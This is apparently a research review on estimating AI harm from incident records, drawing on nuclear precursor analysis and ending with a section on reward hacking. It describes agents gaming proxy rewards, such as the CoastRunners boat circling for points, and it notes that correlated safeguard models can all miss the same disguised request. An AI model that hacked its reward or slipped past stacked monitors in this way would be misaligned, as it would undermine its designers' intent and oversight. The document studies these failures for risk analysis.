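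The total also combines many kinds of incident, which differ in exposure, rate and the share that gets reported. According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases that rely on news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. If people start using AI more for tasks whose failures are more likely to make the news, the total can rise even if the rate for each kind of incident stays the same.

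A constant bias matters less. An editor who finds only a tenth of all incidents every year will still measure the trend correctly, so Mengesha and colleagues prefer comparing two periods to estimating the absolute amount of harm AI causes.

### Estimating use and harm separately

Their framework requires an analyst to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and what period the analysis covers. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately, using direct measurements if any exist, a combination of partial sources if not, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. A harm is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is steady or growing, and "mitigating" if use is growing and harm per use is steady or falling. If use is falling, the harm is "concentrating" when harm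 per use is steady or rising, and "receding" when harm per use is also falling.

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by about 44%. They classified the trend as mitigating. In a simulation of the possible errors, that label had a probability of 58.6%, escalating had 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable.

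Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying their estimate of exposure by the proportion of bad responses, which they inferred from figures that OpenAI had published about its own models. That proportion was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. When they divide harm by exposure, the exposure cancels out, leaving only a weighted average of these proportions. OpenAI had measured its figures on "challenging" conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied them to all such conversations with every company's chatbots. Their conclusion that chatbots became safer per use may well be right, but it rests on one company's tests of its own product. The incident databases supplied only a lower limit on the harm.

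For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the same method produced no classification. Attackers don't publish how often they try, and nobody reports most of their failures, so the exposure is unknown. Withholding a classification seems right, and it is more useful than a trend line because it shows which figure somebody would have to collect.

Abraham and colleagues take a different lesson from public health. Health agencies have to announce what stage an epidemic has reached even when their case counts are poor. Abraham and colleagues define six phases for a kind of AI incident:

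- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion without effective controls
- endemic and unmitigated
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

They want panels of experts to declare the phase, using the databases as one of several sources of evidence. Such declarations are clearly in demand. Four days after a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

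Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to check how good the databases are as evidence, because California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision. They compared the state's monthly figures from 2019 to early 2025 with the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database. The correlation was only 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was not statistically significant even after allowing for reporting delays of up to six months. When they assigned a phase to each month from each source, the two sources agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% by chance. Some mismatch is expected because the state counts minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, and the database recorded at most four incidents a month. Still, the database alone would have provided almost no information about when collisions became more or less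 common.

They then tried to show that expert judgement, apparently their own, could do better. Using only the database and their knowledge of the industry, they picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They did this by assuming that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. But a regulator is supposed to learn from a phase whether the cars are becoming more dangerous per mile, and they assumed the answer. Uber's decision to halve its test crews before the Tempe crash is also a counterexample to the assumption.

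The deepfake study had no official count to check against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025. They estimated exposure from the number of "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, and used Google searches to correct for public attention. After these corrections, incidents rose to a permanently higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The date held up when they varied their settings, but that can't fix the exposure estimate, because stars measure how many programmers like a tool rather than how many fakes people make with it.

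The choice of phase also depended on judgement. Under Abraham and colleagues' own six-phase rules, the years since 2022 count as endemic and mitigated. They instead chose the label "unmitigated", arguing that nobody has shown that any outside intervention reduces the risk at a structural level. Yet they also report that risk fell significantly after TikTok introduced a policy on deepfakes in 2020. A regulator will probably want new measures if the label is "unmitigated", but may be content to keep the existing ones if it is "mitigated". A panel may be the right body to choose the label, but it should publish its reasons too.

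### Why insurers compare incidents with use

Insurers need an incident rate to set a price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a firm that insures AI systems and employs Trout. The analysts combined several data series into an index of incidents involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The series were entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about abuse of their services. A second index, of use, combined numbers of users, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and use by roughly 350%, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the series.

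Dividing observed incidents by use removes exposure from the count equation, but leaves the incident rate multiplied by the share of incidents reported. The ratio would therefore also fall if reporting failed to keep up with use. To explain the whole decline, the share reported would need to have fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That would be a large drop, but not an absurd one for a period in which chatbots went from a novelty to an everyday tool.

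The indices also have problems. One Anthropic series counts banned accounts, a number that depends on how hard the company looked for abuse as well as on how much there was. On the other side of the ratio, longer answers increase the amount of text processed but not necessarily the risk. Leaving out one series at a time can show that no single source produced the result, but not that the sources measure the right thing. Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions.

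They also warn that the worst losses are getting larger. In 2022 a typical story was about an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, but by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. If incidents per use fall by 80% but the average loss per incident grows more than fivefold, the expected loss per use rises. An insurer or regulator who cares about rare disasters will also learn little about them from the average.

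### What companies disclose about their own failures

Companies know more than journalists about how often people use their systems and how often those systems fail. Few laws require AI companies to report incidents, and even fewer require them to make incidents public, but US securities law applies to many of these companies. A company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and it may be liable if it misstates one.

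In a 2026 study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, Chincholikar and Chawla looked for 307 AI incidents in the filings of the companies involved. They found specific descriptions of only four (1.3%), although general language about the risks of AI was common.

Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result on a larger scale. They had language models label incidents and filings by type of risk, and on a sample of 100 incidents the labels agreed closely with a human's. For half of the 1,901 incidents they could compare with filings from both before and after the event, the company mentioned the relevant type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, and just 23 led a company to revise an existing warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved.

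In their filings, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Two incidents involving Google's parent, Alphabet, in November 2024 illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already disclosed that type of risk. A change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet disclosed no such risk before or afterwards. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms mainly when those harms could cost them money. The researchers observed only disclosures, not costs, so they can't rule out that some companies left out risks they should have included.

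The filings thus contain many general claims but very little information about actual incidents. The proportion of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. But investors who read that a chatbot "may" produce harmful answers can't tell whether it already has, and researchers can't use such a statement to correct a count of incidents. Disclosure habits also changed quickly, with the proportion of incidents whose type of risk a company never mentioned falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. If news coverage has changed at a similar pace, analysts can't safely assume that the share of incidents reported stays constant.

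### From a past incident to a new product

A product designer usually wants to know which past failures could happen to their product, which is a narrower question than whether AI in general is becoming more dangerous. To answer it, the designer needs some way to tell which incidents are relevant, but doesn't need to know how often incidents occur.

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a system that ranks 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository by their relevance to a given product. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads the descriptions and assigns each product and incident one value on each of eight features: type of technology, class of model, field of application, deployment setting, scale, intended users, mode of interaction and type of output. The relevance score is

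score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × text similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for a given feature and 0 if they don't. Each β is the weight of that feature, text similarity measures how alike the two descriptions are, and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the score would otherwise be 0.5, a match on type of technology, which has the largest weight (1.178), raises it to about 0.76.

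To learn the weights, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how relevant the incident was to the product in 50,000 pairs. They used 40,000 pairs for training and the rest to check the model's predictions. They then compared RiskLens with a simpler program that used only text similarity, again using GPT-4o to judge which recommended incident was more relevant. GPT-4o chose the RiskLens recommendation in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For an email marketing tool, for example, RiskLens recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler program recommended one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user. On products from the following 20 months, GPT-4o chose the RiskLens recommendation in 85.3% of comparisons.

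In a study with 21 people who knew AI well, participants pointed out considerations the eight features omitted, including vulnerable groups, local law and existing safeguards. Tang and colleagues added 13 features, among them the mechanism of failure, and retrained the system. It then won 224 of 245 comparisons, or 91.4%.

These win rates measure agreement with GPT-4o more than relevance, because the same model supplied the labels that RiskLens learned to predict and then judged the results. A system trained on GPT-4o's labels ought to win when GPT-4o is the judge, whether or not those labels are right. Tang and colleagues had one member of their team judge 50 of the original comparisons and another verify the judgements. The human choice matched GPT-4o's in 86% of them. That is some reassurance, but the sample is small and the people who built the system did the checking. The rise to 91.4%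 isn't clear evidence of improvement either, because GPT-4o was now applying new criteria drawn from the same participants' comments as the new features. A more convincing test would be to have RiskLens rank the incidents known at a product's launch, then compare that ranking with the kinds of failure the product went on to have.

The weights in the expanded system are also a reason for caution. Deployment setting has the largest weight of the 21 features, at 0.839, while mechanism of failure ranks tenth, at 0.356, and existing safeguards rank fourteenth. A match on deployment setting raises a score of 0.5 to 0.70, while a match on mechanism raises it only to 0.59. But two web apps can fail for entirely different reasons. A new product also has no record of failure, so GPT-4o has to predict its likely mechanism from the seller's description.

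To infer from one case to another, a researcher has to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But a researcher who knew the new case well enough to be sure of that might not need the old one. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science.

Steel avoids the circle by comparing mechanisms only at the steps where the cases are likely to differ, since checking one step is much easier than observing the final outcome. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Nobody can ethically test it on people, but toxicologists can compare how the livers of the three species process it, and Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide to humans. Late steps are especially informative because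 differences at earlier steps usually show up there, but relying on a late step works only if every route to the harm passes through it.

The mistranslated "good morning" shows how this might work for AI. The software produced a wrong translation, and the police made an arrest before anyone who could read the original had checked it. Suppose a hospital wants to use similar software to translate patients' discharge instructions. It can compare that last step with its own procedure without knowing everything about the software. If a bilingual nurse reads every letter before it goes out, the arrest is little evidence of the hospital's own risk, even if the technology is identical. Without such a check, the case is a serious warning, although a hospital and a social network would match on few of RiskLens's features. The hospital can also run the software on old letters and have a translator mark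 the mistakes, a kind of test that toxicologists can't perform on people.

Tang and colleagues recognise that matching features has limits, since recording the presence of a safeguard doesn't show whether it would interrupt a particular failure. They leave that judgement to the user. In one of their examples, RiskLens was used on a digital wallet and recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account details. GPT-4o approved the recommendation because such a leak would be critical for a product that stores receipts and other important information. That reason concerns how harmful a leak would be, not how likely it is. To judge the likelihood, an engineer would still have to find out why Character AI's users could see one another's data and then check whether the wallet has the same weakness.

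News reports often don't contain that information. Paeth and colleagues found that many reports of accidents involving automated cars include no technical details that would distinguish one accident from another. An analyst who wants to apply a lesson to a new system may therefore learn more from one investigation like the NTSB's in Tempe than from a hundred entries based on such reports.

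## The Three Mile Island accident and the analysis of near misses

Nuclear engineers have gone further than anyone else in combining general claims with records of particular failures. By the late 1970s, the United States had had too few serious reactor accidents to estimate their frequency by counting them, but it had thousands of reports of failed pumps, valves and power supplies, which plant operators had to file. Engineers used a general model of how an accident could unfold to estimate how close each failure had come to causing a disaster. They call this modelling probabilistic risk assessment, and some researchers now want to apply it to AI.

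### Estimating an accident that had not happened

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so a loss of cooling can melt it. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment also failed. Nobody had records from which to estimate how likely this was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact value.

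The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually known as WASH-1400, replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission. Their team used two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with something going wrong, the initiating event, and moves forward in time, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. To find how often a path leads to core damage, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the way. Suppose a reactor loses its main water supply once every two years, the backup pumps fail once in 1,000 attempts, and emergency injection then fails once in 100. This path leads to core damage 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.01 times per reactor-year, or once every 200,000 reactor-years.

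To build a fault tree, an analyst works backwards from the failure of one safeguard to the faults that could cause it. If any one of several faults is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. If all the faults must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, which is valid only if the faults are independent. For example, if three pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, all three should fail once in a million. In May 1974, all three backup pumps at the Turkey Point plant in Florida failed to start in the same test, partly because someone had overtightened the packings that seal them.

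WASH-1400 put the probability of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the new federal regulator, appointed an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. In its 1978 report, the committee praised the method but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainties. The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the utilities, replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the true risk was probably below the study's estimate and, at worst, less than four times as high. In a later history, the NRC conceded that the WASH-1400 executive summary had presented the low probabilities with more assurance than the limited data justified.

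### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to a steam generator. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. Derivan, then the plant's shift supervisor, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the valve stayed open and coolant kept escaping. The pressure fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank on which the valve sat. The operators apparently trusted the level and cut back the pumps injecting emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and after about 20 minutes the operators stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The plant suffered no serious damage.

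The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC both investigated. According to Devanney's sharply critical account, *A Little Background*, Joe Kelly, an engineer at the company, suggested in November 1977 that it advise its customers. Frank Walters, from the separate department responsible for training and procedures, replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out all right. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, the company's head of emergency cooling, tried again with a stronger memo. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had also identified the danger. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that nobody had passed any of these warnings on to the plants.

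The same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, this time with the reactor close to full power. The relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. More than 100 alarms went off, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind. The operators thought the system was overfilling, so they cut emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and the metal casing of about 90% of the fuel rods failed. The plant still retained almost all of the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel. The commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not cut the injection. Clear instructions based on Davis-Besse might therefore have prevented the accident.

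WASH-1400, the general model, had also contained a warning. It rated small leaks of this kind as much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated, and as capable of doing the same damage. The commission found that the NRC had made no systematic use of the study and that, on the study's figures, people should have expected an accident like this one in the first 400 reactor-years. Those figures hardly support expecting a meltdown that soon. At the study's rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the probability of at least one meltdown in the 432 reactor-years to the end of 1979 was about 2%. At ten times that rate, it would have been about 19%. The accident therefore multiplied the odds of the higher rate, relative to the study's rate, by roughly nine, although this comparison is loose because the core melted only in part.

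### From a recorded failure to a probability

The Lewis committee had recommended that the NRC analyse minor events with the methods of WASH-1400, and in the summer of 1979 the agency set up the Accident Sequence Precursor Program to do so. A precursor is a recorded event that forms part of a possible sequence leading to a major accident. Even a pump's failure in a routine test can qualify. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the programme's first report, covers 1969 to 1979 and uses a four-step analysis.

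The analysts screened summaries of about 19,400 reports, examined 529 of the reports in detail, and kept 169 events as precursors. Each precursor disabled a function needed to control an accident, weakened more than one such function, or was an unusual initiating event, such as a complete loss of outside power.

The analysts drew standard event trees for four initiating events: a loss of the main water supply, a loss of outside power, a small coolant leak and a break in a steam line. If one of these had happened, they began the analysis at that event. If only a safeguard had failed, they estimated how likely an initiating event was while the safeguard was out of action. At Maine Yankee in February 1973, for example, ice kept two valves in the emergency injection system from opening properly. The analysts assumed that such a fault had lasted for half the interval between tests, in this case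 360 hours. At a rate of one small leak per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of a leak during those hours was about 1 in 24,000.

**Estimating whether the remaining safeguards would have failed.** For backup water pumps, the analysts found eight failures. They counted a failure as 1 if nobody could have repaired it in time, 0.5 if someone could have done so at the equipment itself, and 0.1 if it was easy to correct from the control room. The total came to 6.1. They estimated from test schedules and plant records that operators had called on the pumps 5,624 times, so the probability of failure was 6.1/5,624, or about 1 in 900. They scored each precursor by multiplying such probabilities along the tree to get the probability that it would have ended in severe core damage.

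**Adding up the scores.** If p₁ to pₙ are the scores and T is the number of reactor-years, then

frequency of core damage = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ T

Suppose a group of reactors runs for 100 reactor-years without an accident but has three precursors, scored 0.01, 0.001 and 0.001. The scores add up to 0.012, so the estimated frequency is 0.00012 per reactor-year, or about one accident in 8,300 reactor-years. Someone who knew only that no accident had occurred could apply the rule of three and say, with 95% confidence, that the frequency was below 0.03 per reactor-year. The precursors seem to support a figure 250 times lower, but that figure depends on the event tree. If the tree leaves out a path to an accident, or the safeguards share a weakness, the lower figure is wrong.

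### The dispute over the first estimate

Minarick and Kukielka estimated that severe core damage had occurred at a rate of 0.0017 to 0.0045 per reactor-year, or once every 220 to 590 reactor-years. Even the lower figure was more than 30 times WASH-1400's estimate for a meltdown. At the upper figure, the scores add up to about 1.94 over 432 reactor-years, and most of that total came from three events. Three Mile Island contributed 1 because the damage had happened. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama contributed 0.39. The failure of many instruments at Rancho Seco in California in 1978, after someone dropped a light bulb, contributed 0.25.

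The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had founded after the accident, responded that the estimate was thirty times too high. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, set out INPO's reasons for the NRC. INPO's reviewers gave operators more credit for improvising and assumed that repairs made since the accidents would work. They also counted reactor-years into 1982 but no precursors from after 1979, which is hard to defend because it adds exposure without the events that occurred during it. Three Mile Island alone implies a rate of 1/432, or 0.0023, for the period, so no estimate for the 1970s that counted the accident in full could be close to thirty times lower than Minarick and Kukielka's. They had estimated the risk before the repairs, whereas INPO was largely estimating the risk after them.

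In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (1983), Basin, Erdmann and colleagues compared the scores. They worked for the same contractor as Minarick and Kukielka, but not on the original study.

| Precursor | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | 0.39 | Under 0.004 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.25 | Under 0.0004 |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | 0.00125 | Under 0.01 |

The two groups used similar event trees for Browns Ferry. The fire had burned through control cables, and Minarick and Kukielka treated the loss of high-pressure cooling as certain, while INPO gave it a probability of 5%. They also disagreed about two later safeguards, and these differences multiplied together in the final estimates. The facts of the fire could not settle the dispute because it was about what the operators would have done if the situation had worsened.

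NRC staff argued before the ACRS (1983), a committee of experts that advises the agency, that giving the actual accident a score of 1 biased the total upwards. Suppose that a precursor has probability p of ending in core damage. It scores 1 if it does and p if it doesn't, so its average score is p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p². If p is 0.01, the average is 0.0199, almost twice the correct value of 0.01. Analysts can remove this bias by scoring an accident like any other precursor, according to how likely its early stages were to lead to core damage.

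After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range slightly, to between 0.0013 and 0.0035. Minogue considered the frequency of core damage the least reliable of the programme's results, because each step in an event tree relies more on extrapolation and less on observation than the one before. He thought the programme was more useful for identifying the events that most needed attention. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was only 0.00016, but Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, warns against inferring trends in overall risk from the programme's reports, because the analysts kept changing their models and their criteria for selecting events.

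Minarick and Kukielka ranked the 1977 event at Davis-Besse only 44th of the 52 precursors they considered significant. INPO raised its score but none of the other 51. Minarick told the ACRS that the plant's report had contained too little information about the operators cutting back the injection pumps. The event trees were also better suited to equipment failures than to operators turning off working equipment, which Minogue acknowledged was hard to model. The analysis lacked both a good record of the event and a good general model, and a precursor analysis needs both.

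### Learning from events that did not happen

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), asked how organisations can learn when the events that matter most to them rarely occur. They suggested studying what nearly happened as well as what did, since the same circumstances could have produced several outcomes. The precursor programme does this quantitatively. Its score for Davis-Besse, which came through unharmed, estimates how often a plant in the same position would be harmed.

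March and colleagues also recognised that a near miss can support opposite conclusions. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the airline can treat the event as evidence either that collisions are a real danger or that its pilots are good at avoiding them. The engineers at Babcock & Wilcox disagreed about Davis-Besse in this way. Walters took the outcome as proof that the operators had acted correctly, but another engineer warned in a memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

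The memo was right, and its argument was stronger evidence than the outcome. A reactor at full power has far more heat to remove, so the same mistake leaves much less time to correct it. Engineers could check this mechanism against well-established physics. Where people understand the mechanism less well, they will find it harder to tell a lucky escape from a safe system.

March and colleagues called learning reliable when people come to share an interpretation, and valid when that interpretation helps them predict and control events. Event trees are good at producing reliable learning, because two analysts who use the same tree and the same failure rates will get the same score, even if the tree omits what is most likely to go wrong.

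### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a much broader lesson from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that interactive complexity and tight coupling make a technology prone to disaster. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too quickly, and with too little slack, for people to intervene. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident however careful people are, and that extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

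*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* applies Perrow's theory to AI and infers that severe incidents are inevitable over time. But any accident with a fixed probability above zero will happen eventually, so inevitability alone is of little use to a regulator, because the wait could be ten years or a million. The theory is more useful for comparing systems, because it implies that complex and tightly coupled ones should have more of these accidents than others. Testing this would require a measure of complexity and coupling that doesn't depend on knowing which systems have already failed.

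The main reply came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks, a willingness to report errors, and letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. Their cases show that complex organisations can operate safely for long periods. But because the researchers chose organisations with good records, the cases cannot show that these practices caused the safety, or that organisations with worse records lacked them. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of US nuclear weapons. He found many alarming near misses behind an apparently excellent record and judged that the evidence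 favoured Perrow.

Three Mile Island gives Perrow only partial support. The operators faced a confusing combination of failures, and a misleading light made it worse. But the combination was not new, and several people had described it in writing more than a year earlier. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the hazards behind a series of disasters, including Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl, were well known, and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons, though people often regard these disasters as freak accidents. Perrow's defenders could answer that large organisations will always lose some warnings, which is plausible. Even so, a manufacturer can warn its customers by letter without simplifying the reactor.

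### Adapting the method to AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues propose a version of the nuclear method for general-purpose AI. Assessors start from a system's features, such as its capabilities and what it can access, and trace the paths by which these could lead to harm. They then assign each path to broad bands of likelihood and severity and record their assumptions. This is useful even if the numbers are rough, because it lets critics challenge a particular step. But the NRC's programme also relied on three things that AI currently lacks.

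The first is an agreed set of event trees. US reactors were similar enough for analysts to begin with four initiating events and a single outcome, core damage. AI systems have no comparable short list. An agent that breaks into a network and a chatbot that encourages self-harm lead to different outcomes by different paths, and a new model may have abilities that open a path that is missing from the existing trees. Sattison considers mature risk models a requirement for any precursor programme, and notes that if analysts cannot fit an important event into their models, the models may be inadequate. Analysts in an early AI programme would probably find many such events.

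Exposure data is also missing. The estimate for backup pumps depended on knowing roughly how many times operators had needed them. The equivalent for an AI safeguard is the number of times a person or agent attempted what the safeguard was meant to stop. Developers can count the attempts they detect, but undetected successes would be missing from both the count of safeguard failures and the total number of attempts.

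AI safeguards may not fail independently. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, screens its answers with a second model and monitors its users with a third. If each safeguard misses one attempt in 100 and the misses are independent, one attempt in a million gets past all three. But if the three models learned from similar data, the same disguised request may get past them all, just as overtightening made the pumps at Turkey Point fail together. If such a disguise works in one attempt in 1,000, at least a thousand times as many attempts succeed as calculated. An attacker will also keep looking for a disguise that works, whereas the pumps at Turkey Point failed by accident.

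Reporting rules could help with some of this, and some proposals would make AI near misses reportable. Nuclear plants had strict rules and government inspectors on site, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". Yet the report from Davis-Besse lacked the most important detail. A useful report on an AI near miss would have to describe what the people involved did, as well as which safeguards failed and which one finally worked. Engineers could use such reports to decide what to fix first long before anyone could use them to estimate a credible annual probability of catastrophe.

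## Reward hacking: how examples became a general claim

Research on reward hacking mostly moved from examples to theory, whereas nuclear engineers had a general model of a meltdown before they had a partial meltdown to study. People collected odd failures, theorists then defined what the failures had in common, and only recently have testers measured how often the most capable models hack their rewards.

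### The boat and the list

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known example of reward hacking. They had trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. The reward was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a fast race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

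The AI Incident Database lists this as incident 65 and labels it "post-deployment", although the agent was an experiment and harmed nobody. Under the OECD's definition, neither this nor the experiment with altered street signs is an incident.

DeepMind (2020) explained the boat's behaviour with a mechanism that engineers can look for in other systems. Designers often give an agent small rewards on the way to a goal, because it learns slowly if it is rewarded only for the final outcome. These extra rewards can change which behaviour scores best, and in CoastRunners they made circling score higher than racing.

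The 2016 list of safety problems included reward hacking, but a list of actual cases came later. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, combined several scattered collections in *Specification gaming examples in AI* and invited others to submit more. "Specification gaming" is her term for a solution that satisfies the stated objective but not the designer's intent. Her list covers reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions. One evolved circuit was supposed to produce a regular signal, but it picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead. Since such different methods fail in the same way, the cause is probably something they share, which is a stated objective that differs from the designer's intent.

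Krakovna's list can't show how often reward hacking happens, because nobody recorded the experiments in which it didn't. It also can't show how bad the typical failure is, because Krakovna wanted behaviour that was "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", which excludes mild failures, and because people could submit only the hacks they noticed.

In a 2022 experiment, Alexander Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, and agents hacked five of them, a rate of 5/9. Engineers who are trying to avoid flaws should do better than researchers who add them on purpose, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often ordinary projects fail.

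### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the proxy, which the agent is trained to increase. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, the proxy is hackable when there are two policies, π and π′, such that

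J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Switching from π to π′ then improves the score and makes the outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The third policy below is not part of their example. Under it, the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic.

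| Policy | True reward | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen, and attic half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, its score rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. The other proxy is safe as long as the robot never acts at random, because the one room that proxy ignores can't outweigh a room it counts. If the robot can act at random, that proxy is hackable too. Switching from the third policy to cleaning the attic raises the score from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1.

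Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy reward can be hacked. If the available policies include some policy and every slight change to its action probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

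Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore has a fixed direction of steepest improvement, and two functions with the same direction rank all policies alike. If the directions differ, some small change in policy raises one average reward and lowers the other, and by assumption the agent can make that change. This also holds among policies that score close to the maximum or are almost free of randomness, because small changes are still possible there.

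Skalse and colleagues found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, but they stated the result slightly too broadly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each action occurs, do not all lie on one line. A list of only two policies never meets this condition. If the owner prefers one of them, a proxy that agrees copies the true ranking, one that disagrees is hackable, and one that treats them as equal is useless.

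Language models sample their words from probabilities that training can adjust by small amounts. The result about small changes therefore seems to fit them better than the result about finite lists, although a network of fixed size can't represent every policy.

### Why the theorem gives no frequency

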